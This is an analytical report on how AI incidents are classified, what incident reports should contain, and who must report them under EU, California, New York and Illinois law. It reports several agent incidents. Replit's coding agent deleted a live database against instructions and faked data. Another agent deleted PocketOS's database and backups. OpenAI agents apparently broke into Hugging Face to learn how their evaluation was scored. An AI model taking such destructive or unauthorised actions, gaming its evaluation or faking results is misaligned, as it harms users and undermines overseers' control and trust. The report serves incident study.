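An early CSET taxonomy in the AI Incident Database had five severity levels: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* left severity as a future feature. MIT's researchers have since adapted CSET's work and Mylius's scale into one with numerical thresholds, which Thompson presented to NIST in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*.

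| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minimal |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Limited or reversible |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or lasting |
| 4 Severe | Large-scale loss of life, under 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion | Systemic or irreversible |
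| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Civilisational |

The old and new scales treat close calls differently. Suppose a driverless car brakes a hand's width from a pedestrian. The older definition of "severe" includes cases in which a few people were "almost gravely injured or killed", so the event could rank near the top. The current tracker that applies MIT's approach to the database rates reported harm, so it would rate the same event as negligible.

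The levels are very wide because the scale has to leave room for disasters that have not happened, so one death and 99 deaths share a level. They also fit poorly with the law, since events just above California's threshold for catastrophic risk would fall on three different levels of the MIT scale: 51 serious injuries without a death on level 2, 51 deaths on level 3, and a loss of just over a billion dollars on level 4.

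Comparing levels across the columns is doubtful too. A fraud that costs a company $2 million is level 3, and so is an accident that kills 90 people. Mylius says that his scale measures severity only within each category. Yet when MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the scale, asked experts to rate risks, it told them to use the highest level wherever several types of harm were possible, which requires comparing levels across categories.

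### The two events, coded

The MIT causal and domain codes below come from the AI Incident Database's records of the Replit deletion and the Arup fraud (Incident 634). A language model assigned those codes. The GMF, CSET and severity entries are illustrative codings of the reported facts.

| Scheme | Arup video-call fraud, 2024 | Replit database deletion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GMF: goal | Imitating faces and voices (known) | Writing and running code (known) |
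| GMF: method | Generative video and audio models (potential) | Large language model (known) |
| GMF: failure cause | None evident | Failure to follow instructions; excessive permissions (both potential) |
| MIT causal | AI; intentional; post-deployment | AI; unintentional; post-deployment |
| CSET harm | Tangible, occurred: financial loss | Tangible, occurred: damage to property, if data count as property |
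| MIT domain | 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
| MIT severity | 3 Substantial | 1 Negligible or 2 Minor |

The most questionable code is the one for the entity that mainly caused the Arup fraud. The language model chose "AI", but a human coder could well choose "human", since criminals planned the call and collected the money. Coding the fraud as "AI, intentional" implies that the AI itself set out to cheat Arup, and a count of incidents under that heading would mix ordinary fraud with cases of AI systems pursuing harmful goals of their own.

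The Arup fraud is hard to classify under GMF because the software did what its users wanted. A coder might leave the failure cause blank, or might blame the toolmaker for having no safeguard against impersonation. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) sorts incidents into security, misuse and accident, and has a similar problem. McGregor argues that misuse counts as a security incident if a hosted model was supposed to refuse the request. Nobody could apply that test to Arup without knowing which tools the fraudsters used and what those tools' terms allowed.

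The harm codes for the fraud look more certain, but the accounts of the harm also differ. The automated explanation in the OECD's *AI Deepfake CFO Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024) refers to the circulation of "non-consensual deepfake images", which would lead a coder to record a violation of the executives' rights as well as the loss of money.

People classifying the Replit deletion could reasonably disagree about its domain. "Lack of capability or robustness" fits an agent that made a mistake. "Misalignment" might fit one that ignored repeated instructions and then produced fake data, and "overreliance and unsafe use" would fit the decision to let an experimental tool change a live database.

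The severity of the Replit database deletion depends on whether the data was permanently lost, which is disputed. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", but according to the AI Incident Database the agent was wrong that the data could not be restored. None of these accounts includes a financial estimate of the damage. MIT's rule of rounding ambiguous cases down would make the deletion negligible, although it was one of the best-known AI failures of 2025.

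### Classification by language model

A language model produced the complete coding of the AI Incident Database, of which human coders have labelled only part. In Mylius's original tool, a model read the reports of each incident, summarised them and assigned the MIT categories. The tool then rated the severity of each harm in a separate request, which contained only structured facts because commentary in the press reports had led to misclassifications. It also stored a short justification for each decision so that people could trace errors.

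Mylius spot-checked the results and estimated that about 20% of severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points. On a scale with few levels, two points can separate a minor harm from a severe one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses a different system, run by the firm Arcola AI, with 13 harm categories. The new categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation. According to the Initiative, the model's output matches expert consensus about as well as two experts match each other. The supporting article has not been published, so outsiders cannot yet check this claim.

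Published measurements of agreement between raters are few and small. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with human raters in deciding whether each incident matched a narrow question. One question was about injuries involving autonomous vehicles and the other about AI chatbots. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

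| Decision | Model with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: full match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Vehicles: right kind of event | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Chatbots: right kind of event | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The model did well on the overall decision but poorly at judging whether a vehicle incident was the right kind of event. Only three people rated the vehicle cases and four rated the chatbot cases, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that this sample is too small to show that the model and humans are equivalent. They also suspect that one perfect score came from a rater who had seen the model's labels. Above all, deciding whether an incident matches one question is easier than choosing among 24 subdomains.

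In an earlier test of a fuller scheme, described in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five incidents with a new taxonomy of AI security incidents and reached an average agreement of 0.71. ChatGPT's agreement with them was about 0.55, and the study concluded that language models should only support human coders. Models have improved greatly since then, so the human result may stay relevant longer. The researchers disagreed most about harm, which two of them knew less about than the third, and they took this as a sign that coders need guidelines.

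If two experts often disagree, a model can also match their level of agreement and still make many mistakes. One response is to use several models. For the *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which concerns a security community's list of risks, three models independently sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or "out of scope". The analysis treats cases on which they could not agree as ambiguous. Human coders could concentrate on those cases, although three models with similar training may all make the same mistake.

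### Why agents strain these schemes

The older taxonomies have no good category for a system that acts on its own. For example, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is hard to code using the MIT causal fields. OpenAI did not expect its agents to attack another company, so from its side the outcome was unintentional. But METR concluded that the agents broke in to find out how their evaluation was scored. That would make the outcome intentional, which the taxonomy defines as an expected result of pursuing a goal. A coder first has to decide whose goal counts. Timing is also hard to code, because the break-in affected a real company while the agents were still in evaluation.

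Harm taxonomies have a different weakness, because they don't record how the harm happened. In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The harm was much like Lemkin's, and people classifying the two events would probably give them the same labels. But prevention would differ, because the PocketOS agent misinterpreted a routine task, while Replit's agent acted against explicit instructions. In each case an engineer would want to know what the agent had permission to delete and which safeguard should have stopped it.

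The Agent Incident Registry, published in September 2026, has fields for such details. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record has a supporting quotation and a permanent identifier. Coders must enter these facts or mark them as unknown:

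- who acted: the agent, a person relying on its output, or an attacker targeting the AI system;
- how independently the agent acted in the event itself, whatever its maker advertised;
- what started the event, including whether any adversary was involved;
- which safeguards were in place;
- whether a real party suffered harm, or a researcher merely demonstrated that it was possible.

The registry classifies Replit's agent as "semi-autonomous" because it ran several consequential commands without approval but within a task a user had delegated. The registry excludes deepfakes, so it does not cover the Arup fraud.

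In 336 records a generative AI agent itself acted, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. Across the whole registry, only five of the 285 records of security researchers' findings and demonstrations involved harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. The 24% therefore depends mainly on how many researchers publish their findings, and doesn't measure how likely an agent failure is to hurt somebody. The share of records involving harm rises from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents, but Kumar and colleagues don't conclude that harm rises with autonomy, because the mix of sources also changes with the level of autonomy.

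Their most useful finding is that a safety test can miss failures that involve no attacker. The registry contains 92 such failures, and 87 of them caused real harm. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test suite for agent security, involve an attacker's instruction, so a developer who relied on it would not be testing for an event like Lemkin's.

For 390 of its 487 records, the registry's sources have no information on how safeguards performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. One curator assigned or settled the initial labels. A second reviewer checked every record but could see those labels, so the registry has no measure of independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues mark who acted as debatable in 113 records. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how serious the problem looks.

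### Can several taxonomies coexist?

Sidhu and colleagues argue that taxonomies, unlike legal definitions, can usefully differ because each is designed to answer a different question. The coded events largely support this. "Fraud", "financial loss" and "post-deployment" all accurately describe the Arup case, and a researcher can use whichever label fits her question. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 professionals and found that practitioners think about AI harm differently depending on their jobs. Automated coding strengthens the case for multiple taxonomies by making it easy to apply a new one to old records.

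The argument is weaker for schemes that classify the same thing differently. If one severity scale rates a near miss "severe" and another rates it "negligible", the scales conflict and their results can't be meaningfully combined. Financial firms also told Mengesha and colleagues that inconsistent classification between organisations left compliance staff relying on news links shared informally.

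Taxonomies can vary as long as they serve only analysis, but any category that triggers a duty or restricts access needs as much agreement as a definition does. The EU's list of four grave harms is one such taxonomy, since a provider's reporting deadline depends on which harm applies. Categories in a voluntary scheme can also have consequences. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes safety, security and rights incidents, and notes that sharing security weaknesses carries risks while sharing safety hazards is essential to learning. If an exchange restricted access on that basis, a report's label would determine who could read it.

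A coder can move an incident from one taxonomy to another only if the report contains the facts that both require. The AI Incident Database does not name the developers of the deepfake and synthetic audio tools used in the Arup fraud, so no taxonomy could sort that case by product.

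## What should an incident report contain?

Facts about an AI incident disappear quickly because companies overwrite logs and replace software versions, and witnesses forget. A report form preserves the facts its designers included fields for. Since 2025, several organisations have proposed forms with very different contents.

### Five templates

The OECD's form is the broadest. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources, among them the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal of product recalls. They kept 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps. The resulting 29 criteria fall into eight dimensions:

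- incident metadata, such as the title, date and submitter (9 criteria);
- details of the harm (4);
- people and planet, including affected groups and human rights (3);
- economic context, such as the industry (4);
- data and input (1);
- the AI model (3);
- the system's task and autonomy (2);
- other information, including any action taken (3).

Only seven criteria are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm.

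In 2025, Dixon and Frase of CSET proposed components for a mandatory reporting regime. Sidhu and colleagues list five components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context.

The EU has two templates because the AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft that accompanied the September consultation. The Commission published the template for general-purpose models on 4 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's contents match a voluntary code of practice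 that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists the nine items that providers must report.

Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD, CSET and Commission approaches before writing their own template in 2026. In the table, an asterisk marks a mandatory field in the two schemes that distinguish mandatory from optional fields.

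| | OECD | CSET | EU: high-risk systems (draft) | EU: general-purpose models | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence | Timeline | Start, end, detection, and when the provider knew it had to report | Start and end, or best estimates | Start\*, detection\* and end\* |
| System identity | Name and version; developer or deployer | System cards, model cards, datasheets | EU database number, product name, serial and batch numbers, software version | Model involved; evidence of its role | Model name\* and version\*; architecture |
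| Deployment context | Industry, business function, breadth of use, task, autonomy | Surrounding context | Intended purpose; type of operator | No separate item | Intended use\*; actual use; autonomy; connected tools |
| Cause | Relation to the AI system\*; links to data, model or other systems | Detailed categories from the outset | Likely cause, then root causes | Chain of events, then root cause analysis | Suspected factors\*, described and ticked |
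| Harm | Type\* and severity\*; amounts | Type, severity, frequency, remediability, optionality | Eight classes; description of effects | Resulting harm | Type\* and nature\*; economic damage |
| People affected | Groups such as children or workers; number | People and organisations | Estimated number of users | Victim or affected group | Parties affected\*; numbers of users and non-users |
| Corrective action | Prevention, mitigation, ceasing or remediation | No separate component | Action taken; whether the risk assessment still holds | Action taken or planned; advice to authorities | Known safeguards and mitigations |

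The OECD's mandatory fields omit the date, the country, the system's name and the company behind it, because anyone may submit a report and a member of the public may not know which product a bank or hospital uses. But reports without a date or product name are hard to match, so an archive that required only the mandatory fields would struggle to remove duplicates. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more fields mandatory, and a regulator dealing with companies would have good reason to do so.

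The Commission's high-risk draft has the opposite weakness. It identifies a product down to its firmware version and batch number, but has no field for a general-purpose model inside the product. Its "Model" field sits beside the catalogue number and evidently means the model of the product. If twenty companies built tools on the same faulty language model, their reports might never show that the tools shared it.

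The same draft counts only affected users. In the earlier example of the hospital letters, the users are the doctors and the person hurt is a patient, so a provider that read the draft literally could enter zero. Sidhu and colleagues avoid this by counting users and non-users separately.

Dates also cause problems. The OECD framework has no detection date, so analysts cannot calculate how long an incident went unnoticed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission doesn't define "end date", which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own form defines it as the day the system returned to normal. That is clearer, but it doesn't cover systems that are withdrawn for good or harm that continues after the repair.

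### First notice, update and final report

Nobody can complete these forms in the first few days, so Article 73 of the AI Act allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. The Commission's high-risk draft has separate types for initial, follow-up, combined initial and final, and final reports. It also has a type of final report for an event that turned out not to be reportable, with space for the reason. A provider can therefore report a suspicion promptly and correct it later.

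For general-purpose models, the first report covers seven of the nine items, including the dates, the harm and the provider's recommendations for the authorities. The other two, the root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring (including data on near misses), can come later. Providers report what they know and record what is missing. They must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that.

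A provider usually knows almost at once which version was running, when it learned of the problem and what it has switched off. The number of people affected and the start date are often estimates until someone searches the logs. By the first update, staff may have found other customers with the same fault. The cause generally takes longest to find. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, notes how hard it is to infer an AI system's underlying behaviour from what people can observe.

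Sidhu and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by letting reporters mark each date and number as known, estimated or unknown. An "unknown" is clearer than a blank field, which could mean that nobody was hurt, that nobody checked, or that the reporter skipped the question.

Staged reports also have to refer to one another. In Sidhu and colleagues' scheme, the receiving body assigns a reference number to the first report, later reports carry the same number, and the system records when each was submitted. The law firm act legal says one would expect the template for general-purpose models to have a field for the report's status, which implies it lacks one. An official with three reports on the same incident needs to know which is the latest and whether another will follow.

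A final report depends on the evidence that survives until someone writes it. Article 73 requires providers to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. That rule concerns investigations, but an emergency repair can destroy the same evidence if engineers don't save the faulty version. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, providers must track relevant information before any incident happens and keep their documentation for at least five years, according to act legal. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that they must also monitor the press, research papers and incident databases, and let users and other outsiders report problems.

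### One event, reported twice

Suppose the hospital group and the software company in the earlier example had filed a joint report in stages. The form below combines fields from several of the templates, and the details are invented.

| | First notice, 14 March | Final report, 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Initial; the authority assigns number 417 | Final; number 417 |
| Submitted by | Software company (provider), with facts from the hospital group (deployer) | The same |
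| Dates | Start: 3 March (estimated). Detection: 12 March (known). End: 13 March (known) | Start: 4 March (known), the date of the first wrong letter. Other dates unchanged |
| System | Letter assistant, version 5.2, built on another company's language model | The same |
| Use | Drafts letters for patients going home; a doctor should check each one | The same, but many doctors signed letters without checking the doses |
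| What the system did | Wrote "twice a day" where the doctor had written "once a day" | Made this mistake in 40 of 2,300 letters |
| Harm | One patient in hospital for two nights (known) | The same; the patient has recovered |
| People affected | One patient (known); others (unknown) | One patient harmed; pharmacists caught the other 39 mistakes |
| Cause | Suspected: a fault in the updated model | The update also shortened doctors' notes before the model read them. Where this cut off the dose, the model supplied a common one |
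| Action | Assistant off on 12 March; version 5.1 restored on 13 March; version 5.2 and its logs saved | The model receives the full notes; software compares each drafted dose with the prescription |
| Still open | Number of wrong letters; other customers | None; no other customer had installed version 5.2 |

The first notice gives the wrong cause. An archive that kept only that notice would record a model failure, although the faults were in the software that prepared the model's input and in how doctors checked the letters. An engineer who relied on the archive might replace the model and leave those faults in place.

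The early notice is still worth sending. If other hospitals had installed version 5.2, they would have known from the version number which letters to check, weeks before anyone understood the fault. The OECD framework makes reporting the version optional.

A form that accepted only the software company's account would probably have left out the letters that doctors signed without checking, so its explanation would have been correct but incomplete.

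### A record that machines can exchange

Even complete reports are hard to combine if each archive stores them differently. In March 2026 ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a specification, AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE), to deal with this problem. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) states its aim as providing "connective tissue for sharing" between three groups: independent collectors of incident reports, government archives, and companies handling faults in their own AI products.

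In Part 1, ETSI describes a network of directories rather than one central archive. Each entry has a type, a name, an address and a contact, and can point to an archive of incidents, a technical specification, supplementary information or another directory. Anyone can run a directory and copy entries from others, so the network can grow without a central operator. ETSI modelled it on Global CVE, a decentralised system for cataloguing software vulnerabilities.

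The reports themselves go into a "common container", which ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines. It consists of the OECD's 29 criteria and a version number, written in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value. Part of a record for the hospital incident might look like this:

```json
{
  "AICIECCversion": "1.0.1",
  "AICIECCtitle": "Wrong doses in patients' letters",
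  "AICIECCsystemRelationship": "contributing factor",
  "AICIECCseverity": "incident",
  "AICIECCharmType": "physical"
}
```

Eight fields are required. The record above has five and would still need a description, information about the submitter and the location of supporting material. A program in any country could then select all records with physical harm without interpreting each archive's own headings.

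Software checks such records against a schema, a formal list of permitted fields and values. ETSI's printed schema does not yet work. It lacks several commas and has "tbd" in place of web addresses, so a program would reject the schema before it could check any records. Other faults would remain after someone fixed the punctuation:

- The severity list includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster", the OECD's highest level.
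- The list of tasks omits content generation, which is what the hospital's assistant did.
- The harm field accepts only one value, although the accompanying text allows several.
- The field for the submitter accepts a category such as "AI system user" but has no room for a name or email address.

These are easy to correct, but ETSI needs to make the corrections. If each archive repairs the schema in its own way, the archives' records will again be incompatible.

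A larger gap affects staged reporting. The common container has no field for the unique AI incident identifier that Part 1 defines, or for the report's status. A final report would therefore arrive as a new record with no link to the first notice. Archives would have to put a reference to that notice in the free-text field for additional information, where a program might not find it.

When ETSI published the specification, its sample directory had three entries, all ETSI's own. Two were parts of the specification, and the third was an archive whose address was still marked "[TBD]".

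### Lists or free text, detail or burden

Fixed lists of answers make reports easy to count, and the OECD uses them for harm, severity, affected groups and other fields. But whoever writes a list has to foresee the answers reporters will need. One OECD option for the AI system's role is "overreliance and intentional misuse", which covers both a doctor who trusts a draft too readily and a fraudster who fakes a voice, so an analyst cannot tell the two cases apart from that answer alone.

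The Commission's high-risk draft relies more on free text. Reporters describe what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause in a single box. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. Their own form has one box for what the system visibly did, with an instruction to leave out causal explanations, and another for suspected causes, followed by a checklist. Separating the two preserves the observation if the explanation turns out to be wrong, as the one in the hospital's first notice did.

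Fixed fields matter most for dates, products and versions, because software cannot recover details such as a version number if nobody recorded them. Explanations of cause can remain in prose, since software can now sort free text into categories after reports are filed, which weakens the case for long lists of causes.

The right amount of detail depends on what the report is for. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning to authorities and accountability for providers among the purposes of reporting. An early warning needs a few reliable facts quickly. An engineer studying the cause needs logs, the system's configuration and a history of changes, which may take weeks to assemble. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on which of these purposes reports should serve.

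Long forms take time for companies to complete and for officials to read. CSET's proposal is demanding because it combines extensive documentation with mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses. The argument for reporting them all is that small harms can add up to a serious one that no single report would reveal. A short form for minor events would preserve most of that benefit, and the rules for general-purpose models already require more detail for more severe incidents.

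An incident report need not repeat information that is already in a government register of AI systems. Turri suggests linking reports to these registers, which record a system's purpose, techniques and responsible parties. The Commission's high-risk draft can make this link through the EU database number. The provider would still have to enter the software version, because a register may describe the system as it was months before the incident.

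### Privacy and trade secrets

The best evidence about an AI failure is often the text people typed and the answers they received. In the hospital example, this evidence would include patients' names, illnesses and medicines. Removing names gives limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data.

The template for general-purpose models reduces the problem in the first report, because the provider has to describe the available evidence but not attach it. A hospital could keep the original letters under restricted access and tell the authority what they contain. The problem is harder to avoid in the final report, because its root cause analysis must cover the inputs that led to the harmful output. If engineers can find an invented prompt that produces the same error, it could replace a patient's real notes.

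People who report incidents may also need protection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats reporter anonymity as one of seven main choices in designing a system. The form by Sidhu and colleagues requires a first name and surname, which could deter an engineer who wants to report an employer. Turri recommends a channel that removes identifying details, as aviation does. If an authority knows the reporter's name but removes it before sharing the report, it can still ask the reporter questions, which it could not do if the report were fully anonymous.

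Companies have their own reasons to withhold details. Datasheets can reveal how a developer trained a model, and the OECD's optional field for steps to reproduce an incident could give attackers instructions. Perset and colleagues intend information sharing to respect privacy, intellectual property and security laws, but none of their 29 criteria records whether an answer is confidential. ETSI's directory can restrict access to a whole archive, for example to members, but its common container has no way to restrict access to a single field. A company would have to write one version for the regulator and another for everyone else, and the two could become inconsistent as the incident is updated.

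A company may also fear that an honest report will be used against it. The Commission's high-risk draft includes a statement that submitting the form is not a conclusion that the AI system failed or caused the incident. act legal notes that reporting under the rules for general-purpose models is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. If a company writes in its final report that doctors signed letters without checking them, the injured patient's lawyer would be interested despite the disclaimer.

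## Who must report today, to whom and how soon?

Whether a company must report an AI incident depends on where it operates, what kind of system it makes and how badly someone was hurt. By late 2026, two reporting duties specific to AI incidents applied in practice: one in the EU for the most capable general-purpose models, and one in California for frontier developers. New York and Illinois add their own on 1 January 2027. The EU's broader duty, in Article 73 of the AI Act, began to apply on 2 August 2026, but because of a law passed a few weeks earlier, it appears to bind nobody until December 2027.

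All five duties fall on the company that develops the AI, and none on the organisation that uses it.

| | Who must report | To whom | First report due | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 in some cases | Each member state sets its own; the AI Office can fine up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
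| EU, Article 55 and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations, as the governor's office announced in 2025 |
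| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | The state's emergency agency and its attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Victims cannot sue under the Act |

### Article 73 after the July 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it has reason to link the system to the incident. The report is usually due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure or is part of a breach that harms people in several countries. The authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

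In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main duties on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The new dates cover only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the general start date of 2 August 2026, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms.

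The delay seems to affect Article 73 in practice. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Article 111(2) also exempts any high-risk system already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply to it, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. That exemption covers the whole Act except its list of banned practices. A recruitment tool that was on sale in November 2026 is therefore not covered by the reporting duty now, and still won't be in 2028 unless its design changes significantly.

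This is an inference from the wording, and a regulator could dispute it. Lawmakers could have listed Article 73 with the rest if they had wanted to delay it, and the Act's annexes already identify the high-risk uses. Those points answer the argument from Section 1 fairly well, but they do little to answer the one from Article 111(2). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also reads that article as exempting existing systems unless their makers substantially modify them.

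The exemption could last a long time because, according to the Omnibus's preamble, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. If a company buys a recruitment tool in 2031 that was released in 2027 and hasn't changed since, the provider may have no duty to report the tool's failures. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

Article 26 requires deployers to tell the provider at once about a serious incident, but this duty is in Section 3, so it won't apply until December 2027 or later. The Omnibus took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

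The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, instead of to each country's authority. The same applies to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Reports on systems built on a company's own model still go to the national authorities if the systems belong to regulated products or critical infrastructure, or if a law enforcement body, border authority or financial institution provides them. If a faulty update to a system that the AI Office supervises harmed people in six countries, the provider would file one report, and the AI Office would pass it to the country where the provider or its representative is based.

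Penalties also depend on who supervises the company. The Act's list of breaches that carry heavy fines omits Article 73, so each member state sets the penalty for failing to report, which may be only a warning. The AI Office has broader powers, because the Omnibus lets it fine the companies it supervises for infringing any applicable provision, listed or not. Both the AI Office and national authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

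Providers still lack final guidance on reporting. Latham & Watkins expected the European Commission's final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but there was no clear sign of one by late 2026. The Commission's announcement links only to the September 2025 draft and its template. The delay does little immediate harm, because apparently nobody is bound until December 2027.

### General-purpose models in the EU

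The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, National Law Review notes. Article 55 still requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so it can cover developers that California's law does not.

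The code of practice replaces the vague "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for providers that sign it. According to act legal, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. For infrastructure disruptions and deaths, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the reporting process.

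The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 73 and matters most for agents. It lets the AI Office learn of a break-in that hurt nobody. A provider that has not signed the code has no fixed deadline, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that it had reported quickly enough, and the code's deadlines are the obvious comparison. The Commission has been able to fine these providers only since 2 August 2026.

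### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

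The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The statute does not require the developer to say which version was running, what caused the failure or how many people it affected. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but does not have to. In the earlier hospital example, where the first notice blamed the wrong component, California could not have required a correction under this section.

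The public will see little of these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. CalMatters (2025) notes that even those copies may omit details the company calls trade secrets.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days under California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The encyclopaedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* also lists a 24-hour limit for imminent danger. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and oversees the law. The office can write rules,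 so the details may change.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The requirements for safety frameworks and audits start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The reporting section sets no later date, so developers should expect it to apply from 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, its four-part form, its optional amendments and its exemption from records requests. Unlike California's law, it requires a report within 72 hours to two bodies, the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

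The Illinois bill's reporting section applies to every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. The framework and audit requirements apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill itself as applying to that group. McDermott also notes that the bill creates no private right of action, so a victim who learned of an unreported incident would have to persuade the state to act.

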